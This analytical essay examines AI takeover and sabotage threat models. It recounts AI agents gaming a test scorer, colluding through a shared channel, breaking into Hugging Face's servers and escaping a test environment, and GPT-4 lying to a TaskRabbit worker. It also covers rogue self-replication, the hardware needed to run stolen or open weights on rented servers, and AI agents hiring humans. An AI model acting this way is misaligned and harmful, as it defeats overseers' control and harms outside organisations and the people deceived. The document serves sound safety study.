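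Failure would also be worse for the AI than in many other plans, because exposure could start a search for its copies. The plan involves deceiving people and then hurting them, so any inhibitions produced by training would weigh against it. The plan is also slow, so the AI would have to care about results months or years away. Carlsmith suggests that if an AI can take over only by specific means, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, fairly imprecise training against those acts might be enough to stop it.

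The AI could also seek power by waiting, or by gathering money and influence legally. Some critics of takeover arguments point out that people with very different values mostly live alongside one another without trying to seize everything. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares argued in 2015 that a rational agent trades for resources only when taking them by force would be too risky or use too many resources, or when something else in its goals rules out force. They expected these limits on force to offer people little protection against a superintelligence. But the AI in the sabotage scenario still needs to hire people, so it is much closer to the position in which trade makes sense.

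An attack could still be rational for an agent with very little to lose. The agent in Bollinger and colleagues' story expects its developers to modify it or shut it down, so even its best benign option is poor, which makes a long shot more attractive. It also would not have to decide on an attack at the start, because early steps such as earning money commit it to very little.

Carlsmith's framework also assumes that the AI judges its chances reasonably well. An overconfident agent might try a plan that a better-informed one would reject, and a failed attempt could still kill people. The comparison may not matter for an agent like ChaosGPT, whose maker supplied the hostile goal.

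### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The best evidence on how current agents behave when they can't reach a goal by permitted means comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them access to agents' messages and more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

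OpenAI was testing models with ExploitGym, which requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models had reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the incident.

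OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some, mostly those with impossible tasks, discovered they could leave messages in a shared internal system. Within a few days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answer for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that an automatic scorer would inspect their records and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, although OpenAI had not set one up and they could have passed by handing in their answers.

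The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. An agent found working login credentials on the internet, and later discovered a way to make the company's servers release data they should not have released. About 700 agents eventually joined in, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

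Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026) in late July, said that the agents were looking for answers. Fortune quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. They used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

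The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test. The tools did not identify a wish to harm Hugging Face or anyone else as a motive.

Much of this looks like instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in getting infrastructure or credentials the group could share, and agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Self-preservation was less evident. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, particularly when they thought their own task was already lost. This is consistent with the theory, under which an agent has a reason to survive only while surviving helps it reach its goal.

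In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had weak inhibitions. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Most carried on, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

The agents were willing to break into a company's servers, but they were more careful about contacting a person. One agent had gained access to email credentials and considered emailing a researcher to ask for a dataset. It asked the others for permission, another agent vetoed the message as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. This is only one exchange, but it seems at odds with a scenario that depends on deceiving people.

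Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs working together, and these agents did so on a large scale, with coordinators assigning jobs to others. But around 95 percent of them ran on the same model. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which might explain some of the behaviour. It is much less clear that systems from rival companies, serving different users, would cooperate like this.

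The incident is strong evidence that current agents can take coordinated, unauthorised action against a company that had nothing to do with their task. It doesn't show that they wanted to hurt people, but it also doesn't rule out that they would have done so for a good enough score, because OpenAI and the investigators excluded more severe harm from the inquiry. Most of the analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

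### Reading the motive

Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* treats the break-in as reward hacking that spread to another organisation. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI's technical report called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. These descriptions are compatible, because a system that attacks outsiders to improve its test score is misaligned even if a higher score is its only goal.

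Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control the development of its successors. One reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, since a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator.

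That explanation would make the agents' motives less sinister, but their behaviour might not be. Cotra's own scenario also gives a reason to doubt that an AI would choose the sabotage plan. In it, the AI stays on its developer's hardware, and people keep supplying it with computing power and better models until governments and armed forces depend on it. An AI that could do this would have little reason to move to scattered computers and rely on strangers until somebody discovered it and forced it out.

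Later disclosures suggest that agents have escaped their limits more often than the public knew. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations.

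The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. The incidents in the news report involve break-ins, unauthorised internet access and misuse of other organisations' services, and the report mentions no attempt to injure anyone.

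## Could an AI keep running on computers scattered around the world?

An AI that has copied its weights out of its developer's data centre needs other computers to run on. An ordinary disk can store the weights, but running the model is harder. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the processors must process billions of weights to produce each one. They can do this at a useful speed only if the weights are in fast memory attached to the processors, and most computers have very little of that memory.

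### What one large model needs

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in November 2026, makes a convenient example because it is open-weight. Anyone can download the file, so an agent built on it would not have to steal anything. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. If each parameter takes up 8 bits, or one byte, the weights need

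1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,050 gigabytes.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model's 1,050 gigabytes need at least 14 of them. If engineers round each parameter to 4 bits, 7 are enough, but the model loses some accuracy.

| Bits per parameter | Size of weights | H100s (80 GB each) | Servers with eight H100s | Gaming cards (24 GB each) |
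|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 27 | 4 | 88 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 14 | 2 | 44 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters for any one token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because different tokens use different parameters and all of them have to be kept in memory.

The figures in the table cover the weights alone. A running agent also needs memory for the text it is processing, including its instructions and the record of what it has done. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, an online hardware calculator, puts this at 352 kilobytes per token for the model's predecessor, which had 675 billion parameters. At that rate, 256,000 tokens, the most the older model can handle, would need about 90 gigabytes, more than a whole H100 provides.

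If the newer model needs about as much memory per token as the older one, a server with eight H100s could hold the 4-bit weights and have 115 gigabytes left over, enough for about ten agents with 32,000 tokens each. Mistral's guidance for the older model is consistent with this arithmetic. Mistral recommends a single server of H100s at 4 bits, but a server of newer processors with more memory at 8 bits.

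### Homes and rented servers

A typical home computer therefore can't host a model of this size. Even at 4 bits, the model would need 22 good gaming cards, and most home computers don't have even one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, described a prototype of malicious software that used a language model already installed on the computer it attacked. The prototype worked with some help from its maker, but most computers have neither a language model nor a chip powerful enough to run one. The maker said the technique would work only on machines like his gaming desktop and on a new class of PCs with AI hardware.

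A home computer can run a much smaller model. One with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a single gaming graphics card. An AI could therefore spread to many homes if it ran there as a much less capable model.

The AI could also try to join many home computers into one large machine. This would solve the memory problem, but delays in sending data between the computers would slow it down. A common way to split a model is to give each machine a few of its layers, the successive stages of the calculation. Every token then has to pass through all the machines in order, and an agent cannot start on its next token until the previous one is finished. If 20 machines in different cities each took 50 milliseconds to pass on their results, one token would take a second, and an agent that needed 10,000 tokens to think through a problem would take nearly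 three hours. Inside a single server, the processors exchange data so fast that this delay hardly matters.

The machines could work for other agents in the meantime, so total output would fall less than each agent's speed. But the capacity of the links also limits total output. If a very large model passes about 32 kilobytes per token from one machine to the next, an ordinary data-centre link of one gigabyte per second could carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could carry fewer than 80.

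For these reasons, a capable AI scattered around the world would probably consist of complete copies, each running on its own server or small group of servers. The copies would send each other ordinary messages, which would be tiny compared with the data moving within each copy, so they could run in many countries without fast links between them.

Servers of this kind are expensive to buy but easy to rent. At an illustrative price of $1 per processor per hour, a server with eight H100s costs $8 an hour, or about $70,000 a year. A skilled freelancer can earn that much, and so could an AI if it could do comparable work and get paid for it. Whether an agent can keep one or two copies running therefore depends mostly on whether it can earn the equivalent of a steady salary.

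### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) is the fullest early analysis of how large a population of rogue AIs could grow. METR defines rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut them down.

The 2024 analysis used 10,000 H100-equivalents as its benchmark for a large rogue population. On the assumptions above, this is enough for 1,250 servers running Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, which could support perhaps 12,500 agents at a time. That would be like the staff of a large company working day and night, but far fewer than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies.

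At a dollar an hour, 10,000 processors would cost

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $1 = $87.6 million a year.

METR estimated that rogue agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured even a small share of the market in business email fraud. That would cover the rental bill several times over at this price, and would still cover it if the price doubled. But the agents might struggle to capture that share, because fraud is competitive, victims, banks and police all adapt, and other people would be using AI to detect it. The estimate shows that existing crime brings in enough money to support a large population of agents, but not that the agents could get it.

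METR looked for a barrier that would decisively prevent large-scale replication and did not find one. Even if an agent could earn money, obtain hardware and evade the authorities separately, having to do all three at once for a long time might still stop most attempts. METR's staff disagreed about the threat, and the organisation decided to give it a lower priority than other threats.

METR kept assessing rogue replication, though. Its late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered two dangers, rogue replication and AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. METR found that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours 40 minutes. An aggressive projection of the trend put that length at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

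METR considered even this too little for rogue replication. It estimated that an expert would need more than 20 hours to set up a system that could run a language model and survive hardware failures. A rogue agent with its own servers would presumably need such a system. METR also noted that agents did worse in messy real settings than on tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR judged rogue replication very unlikely within six months if the trend held. That period has ended, and METR had warned that a technical breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend.

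### Could governments keep the hardware away from it?

The argument over whether this threat deserves attention began before METR's analysis appeared. In May 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who worked at a French AI safety centre, published *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. He argued that once an open-weight model could earn a dollar for each hour of processor time, it could pay for its own copies. Their number would grow exponentially at first and then probably level off, but by then it might be impossible to get rid of them. The original model file would already have been shared too widely to delete, and agents could lie dormant on local machines and return later.

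Segerie did not expect the first such agents to kill anyone, but he worried that competition among the copies would then favour those best at surviving. He gave a 60 percent probability that AI able to replicate, hide and adapt fully would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control, and he called for a nonproliferation treaty.

A commenter on the post replied that this was not a compelling threat model for AI at or slightly above human level. The rogue copies would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to evade detection. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improved their models, with far less computing power. The commenter thought a much greater danger came from the millions of other models that people would deploy deliberately, some of them on very sensitive work.

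The disagreement about hardware grew out of this exchange. One side agreed that stopping rogue agents from making money through crime would be hard, but thought stopping them from spending it on computing would be relatively easy. Large models need large machines, a limited number of companies sell or rent those machines, and governments could require the companies to check their customers. An operation would also become easier to detect as it grew.

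The other side doubted that anyone could close off the whole supply of processors. Suitable ones, including gaming cards, were already spread around the world, and nobody was tracking them. The week before, one participant in the discussion had rented three servers with eight H100s each without having to prove their identity. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict rules, other countries might choose looser ones. If the AI operated as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, governments might find it as hard to eliminate as an insurgency or a network of hackers.

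The rental anecdote shows that controls were weak in 2024, but it doesn't show that governments would fail if they tried. The comparison with insurgencies is also limited, because insurgents can live among a population that feeds them, while each cell running a large model needs several specialised processors and a steady supply of electricity. However, checks on the sale of new machines don't affect those already sold.

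The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The person who argued for separate cells claimed only that roughly human-level AIs might be difficult to shut down completely. He did not expect rogue AIs to get even 5 percent of the world's processors, and he thought their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over new processors. The critic mainly denied that such AIs could compete with the companies. Both can be right, in which case restrictions on hardware would keep a rogue population small without eliminating it.

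A small population of AI agents would be a poor basis for taking over the world, but it might be enough for the sabotage scenario, since finding and instructing hired people requires only a few agents and one rented server could run ten. Making the agents capable enough would be harder than running enough of them. If planning a catastrophic attack takes a model as large as today's best, controls on large machines would hinder it, but they would hardly affect a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

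The two sides also disagreed about whether a slowdown in AI development would help rogue agents. The agents fall further behind if AI companies carry on at full speed, but they could catch up by ignoring a slowdown that governments impose on the companies once the risks are obvious. The critic replied that governments able to agree on such a slowdown could presumably also agree to restrict the agents' hardware. This is plausible for large data centres, but controlling every small group of processors may be much harder than supervising a handful of companies.

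### What the tests have found

People have claimed for some time that AI can replicate itself, but these claims depend heavily on what counts as replication. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* examines an early experiment in which a model copied its weights and supporting software to another file system and adjusted its approach after errors. This fell short of METR's standard for autonomous replication, because copying files between computers that someone else has supplied and paid for is only a small part of that standard. An agent must also obtain resources and keep itself running.

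RepliBench, the 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues, includes tasks such as buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing financial firms' identity checks on new customers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent.

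The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access. Since an agent has to complete the stages in sequence, its chance of overall success can be much lower than its average success rate across the stages. An agent with a 60 percent chance at each of four stages would complete them all only 13 percent of the time, unless it could retry. The UK AI Security Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to remain undetected. It had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

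In May 2026 the Berkeley group Palisade Research reported experiments in which models were told to break into computers that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, and to leave a working copy of a model there that could continue the attack. According to the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate rose within a year from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's.

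In the tests behind the 81 percent figure, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than themselves, because their own weights are not public, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*. When Qwen models had to copy themselves, a version with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 19 percent of attempts and a smaller one in 33 percent. In one run, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters spread through four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes of a single instruction. The last copy was still active when the researchers stopped the experiment.

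Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, concluded that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports both his view and that of Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist. O'Reilly described the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that he did not think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could feasibly copy itself, because it would need too many resources.

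O'Reilly's objection is a good one against an AI that spreads by breaking into well-monitored companies. It applies less to an AI that rents its servers, since customers of rental firms download large open models all the time. Watkins's objection depends on the size of the model, and the worked example supports him for now. The models that Palisade saw copying themselves were roughly a tenth to a fortieth the size of Mistral Large 4. The experiments therefore show that small models can spread across weakly defended machines, but not that an AI able to plan a catastrophe could do the same.

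Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes experiments that Anthropic announced that October on whether models could spread by themselves through poorly secured household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security. Anthropic expected small models to complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

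Reuters noted that the devices included smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, far more memory than such a box usually has, so it probably could not run well there. Anthropic expected small replicators that carry their own weights to arrive somewhat later, and thought that replicating systems would probably spread slowly and depend on insecure computers that are easy to find. It also warned that they would be hard to shut down because they could not be switched off from one central point. An AI spreading through household devices could be a serious nuisance without gaining the computing power that the larger scenarios assume.

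An agent can avoid the memory problem if somebody else runs the model. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents built with software such as OpenClaw. A user defines such an agent with text files totaling around 50 kilobytes, and the 4-bit weights of Mistral Large 4 are about ten million times as large. The agent can copy its instructions and memories almost anywhere and pay a commercial provider to run the model, much like the version in Bollinger and colleagues' story that buys AI services.

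*Personality self-replicators* predicts that, in early cases, these agents will rely on leading commercial models. They could then use a very large model without finding 14 processors to run it, but the provider could read their requests and close their accounts. As open-weight models improve, more of these agents could switch to running them on rented servers. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag between the best closed and open models at four to eight months, so an agent that switched would lose some ability, though perhaps not much.

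## Could an AI hire or trick people into doing its physical work?

In the sabotage scenario, an AI that can pay for its own servers still needs people to do its physical work. It hires taskers, who take single jobs online and may not know who is paying them or why. Businesses already hire people this way, so software could plausibly post a job and send a payment. It is much less clear that an AI could get strangers to do a long series of jobs properly, for a purpose nearly all of them would reject, before one of them went to the police.

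### The TaskRabbit test

The first well-known case of an AI using a hired person dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test the model beforehand. In one test, the model faced a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs.

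Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) reproduces the exchange. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker helped.

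VICE's *GPT4 hired unwitting TaskRabbit worker* concluded that GPT-4 had deceived a real person to get what it wanted, though it noted that OpenAI had published only an outline of the test. According to the Alignment Research Center's own record, the testers themselves told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a commercial service that solves them, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They also gave it the login for an existing TaskRabbit account.

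According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a blog post critical of the test, ARC also supplied a debit card with $250 on it. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, from the same blog, points to a note in ARC's report that appears only when readers hover over the text. In the note, ARC admits it had no good tool for letting the model use web pages. A researcher browsed for the model, following its commands.

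The testers supplied the goal, the idea of hiring someone, the account and the money, but nobody told the model to deceive the worker. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that a 2023 model would lie to a stranger when the truth would hinder its task, but very weak evidence that it could have organised the job alone. The browsing problem is now mostly solved, because later agents can use websites without a person at the keyboard. The worker's job was also entirely digital, so the test could not show whether an AI can get physical work done.

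### A marketplace for AI employers

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical jobs. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, is a software engineer who had worked on cryptocurrency projects. According to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*, he built the site in a weekend. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* quotes the site's slogans, including "robots need your body".

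An agent can connect to RentAHuman through an API, which lets one program give instructions to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. It can then search profiles by skill, location and price, or post a job and wait for people to apply. The site suggests hiring someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event. It holds the payment in escrow until the worker sends back proof and the employer, after approving it, releases the money.

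The claimed number of workers rose very fast at first and then more slowly. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported more than 81,000 registered workers in the first days, but only about 80 active AI agents. Liteplo's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user. By July the claimed total was 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and RentAHuman's page gives more than 787,000. All these figures come from the company, and a worker's profile doesn't show that anybody is available for work.

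People seem to have completed far fewer jobs. In the first days, Futurism found a $40 job collecting a package from a San Francisco post office that had attracted 30 applications and was still undone after two days. The Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for jobs, as The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts. One was to put up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was on his way, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He earned nothing in two days, and every job turned out to be advertising for an AI start-up.

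Many of the completed jobs also look like publicity. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early advertisement that offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid for it. The article concludes that the site is probably a gimmick.

It is also unclear how much the agents do on their own. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, followed a job from March 2026 in which an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. The agent's anonymous operators said it came up with the idea, chose among about 70 candidates and made almost all the decisions. They admitted stepping in a few times to make sure the lobster would be well treated.

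They also had to tell the agent what the worker had sent, because it could not see photographs or video. The agent complained to the worker only after they mentioned that the footage did not show the moment of release. The agent said it had released the $270 fee, while the worker said he had worked for two days and not received it. An AI that directs physical work has to know whether the work was done, and this one depended on people for that too. Models that can interpret images would do better, but a photograph can still mislead them about what happened outside the frame.

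### What the job posts contained

Press reports tend to pick out the strangest jobs. Two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), took a more systematic approach in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They examined all 303 posts that RentAHuman's public interface returned on 20 February 2026, the earliest of which dated from 5 February. Each researcher labelled every post without seeing the other's labels, and the two then discussed their disagreements.

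One post can have places for many workers, and some advertisements for social-media followers had 500. The 303 posts had 12,049 places in total, exactly the number of "bounties", or jobs, shown on the site's homepage. Mehta and Deshkumar think the homepage was counting places. If so, its figure was about 40 times the number of separate posts they could find.

Hardly any of those places had a worker in them. One sentence in the paper puts the share of posts that were filled or partly filled at 97.4 percent, or 295 of 303. That cannot be right, because the paper's own table of statuses lists 37 posts as completed, 39 as assigned and 9 as partly filled, a total of 85, or 28 percent. The 295 must be the number of filled places:

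295 ÷ 12,049 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

Another table in the paper gives a fill rate of 0.8 percent, and the total number of applications is 50,953 in the text but 29,953 in that table. By any of these figures, far more people applied than got work. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that other employers also took work without paying, because 35 of the 37 completed posts had no worker on record. But employers may have just closed posts they no longer needed.

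#### Who was hiring

Of the 303 posts, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 API and MCP posts (32.7 percent) "programmatic". RentAHuman's server records the channel, so the employer cannot choose the label.

A programmatic post does not prove that an AI decided to hire anyone. A person can write a short script that sends jobs through the API, or tell an AI assistant exactly what to post through MCP. The researchers found other signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, many posts reused the same wording, and some asked workers to send results to addresses where a program would collect them. This makes it unlikely that somebody typed each post by hand, but a simple spam program would leave similar signs even if a person made every important decision. Account names such as "Claude" are not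 proof either, because employers can change them.

The classification can also undercount automated posts, because an AI that used the website through a browser would count as a human. The true share may therefore be higher than a third. Workers had even less information than the researchers, since the site described the employer as human in 300 of the 303 posts.

In one of the paper's examples of an AI reaching into the physical world, an agent named "Clawdia" posted a request for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The researchers saw no sign of human review, but the agent was apparently running an errand for its own user, since the post, which Joshua Krook quotes in a legal paper, begins "My human David needs someone to meet him today".

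Mehta and Deshkumar say they observed people using the site for abuse, but they list as only "partially observed" the cases where autonomous agents pursued aims their users had not approved. They found no case of an outsider hijacking an agent to post jobs, though they think the site's design makes it possible.

#### What they were asking for

The researchers sorted the abusive posts into six classes.

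| Kind of abuse | Posts | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 | $10 |
| Opening accounts for fraudulent use | 8 | $13 |
| Artificial social-media activity | 5 | $1 |
| Abuse of referral and promotion schemes | 5 | $4 |
| Posing as somebody else professionally | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 |

The median price across all the posts, including harmless ones, was $25 per worker after excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. The paper's summary applies that figure to the abusive tasks, but most kinds of abuse were cheaper.

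The label "abuse" covers some fairly innocent posts. Seven of the twelve in the largest class came from an automated system that paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another asked for photographs of a glacier. Mehta and Deshkumar include such posts because somebody could use the same method on a more sensitive target. That is true, but it means their count includes potential as well as actual harm. The classes also add up to only 35 posts, while the researchers count 51 abuse cases when they test screening methods, and they do not explain the other 16.

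Their seven screening rules were based on features such as certain keywords, or a large number of places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 posts, only one of which the researchers had labelled harmless. At the time the site seemed to have no such screening. The result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 posts, and nobody has tested them on new ones. The researchers concede that a careful employer could evade the rules. They would help least against the sabotage scenario, in which the AI would try to make each errand look ordinary.

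This abuse is mostly petty fraud, and none of it resembles an attack on people or infrastructure. It also did not begin with AI. Mehta and Deshkumar cite studies from 2011 and 2012 that found similar abuse in about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com. Workers could do 91.7 percent of the RentAHuman jobs remotely. The paper reports that 14 jobs required somebody to be in a particular place, although the remaining 8.3 percent would be 25 jobs.

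The study does support the idea that people will take doubtful jobs from employers they know nothing about. One employer sought somebody to take on another person's professional identity, with "discretion" required, and a related post from the same employer drew 72 applications. The request for help with login codes drew 79. Some applicants may have been careless, desperate or automated, and applying for a job is easier than doing it. But an AI trying to hire workers would probably not have trouble finding applicants.

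### Workers who do not know the purpose

Most people would refuse to take part in a mass attack, so the scenario usually depends on their not knowing that they are part of one. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares the AI to the leader in a heist film, who is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan. An AI could split a crime into legal errands and give each one to a different tasker. The lawyer writing for JURIST makes the same point about spying on a private individual. He adds that a machine could produce hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write an email.

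English law has long dealt with people who use others in this way. In an old case that Krook describes, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, although he had not handed the apple to the child. It did not convict his wife, who knew nothing about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and responsibility falls on the person who arranged the crime.

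If an AI arranged the act, responsibility passes up to the AI, which cannot be convicted because it has no legal personality and, in law, no mind that could be guilty. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms done by machines whose behaviour their makers could not foresee.

He works through five scenarios, including an agent that commits a crime its user never wanted, a user who deliberately orders one, and a user whom nobody can identify. For each, he asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the tasker would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. The party in question is clearly liable in one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party is not liable in nine.

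The count overstates the gap, because five of the nine are the AI itself, which can never be liable under current law. A more useful test is whether a whole scenario leaves nobody to prosecute. That could happen if the user meant no harm or has disappeared, the developer could not have foreseen the crime, and the taskers knew nothing. A rogue AI like the one in the sabotage scenario fits this description quite well, since no user is still directing it.

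Taskers can sometimes be prosecuted. Someone who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may count as wilfully ignorant, and Krook expects courts to demand more care from taskers as the risks of working for AI agents become better known. He proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty intent, for users and taskers where the danger is common knowledge, and for developers where their systems endanger society as a whole. He rejects punishing the AI, because the same model could start again in a new session or under a new account.

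Strict liability for taskers would give them a reason to ask who they are working for. But it might also punish people for errands that would have looked harmless to anybody. Many taskers would presumably not know the rule existed, since most earn very little.

The gap matters less for stopping an attack than for punishing one, because police can seize a package or warn a target without a suspect they can convict. Krook observes that when nobody can identify the user, the tasker may be the only identifiable human in the case. He sees this as a danger to taskers, because the authorities might be tempted to blame them. But he also notes that what the AI told a tasker could be the only evidence of who was responsible. Taskers who helped because they didn't know about the attack have much less reason than guilty ones to destroy messages or refuse to talk, which makes them good witnesses.

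Keeping workers ignorant also causes practical problems for the AI. Workers who don't know what a job is for cannot tell which details matter or notice that something has gone wrong. The purpose of some jobs is also hard to hide. Collecting a parcel could be part of almost anything, but somebody has to carry out the final, harmful step, and the work becomes harder to describe innocently as that step approaches. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI avoids this problem by giving its one helper a task whose result nobody could recognise, but this works only because the technology is imaginary.

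### Talking people round

The AI would have to persuade workers who have doubts, and AI systems have become very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions. It was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

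The donations make this better evidence than a change of opinion in a survey, because people gave up money. But a donor gives a modest sum to something most people approve of, while a saboteur risks prison and may have to hurt somebody. Skill at soliciting donations would probably help an AI explain away an odd errand, but it is a much bigger step to conclude that the AI could turn an ordinary person into a knowing accomplice.

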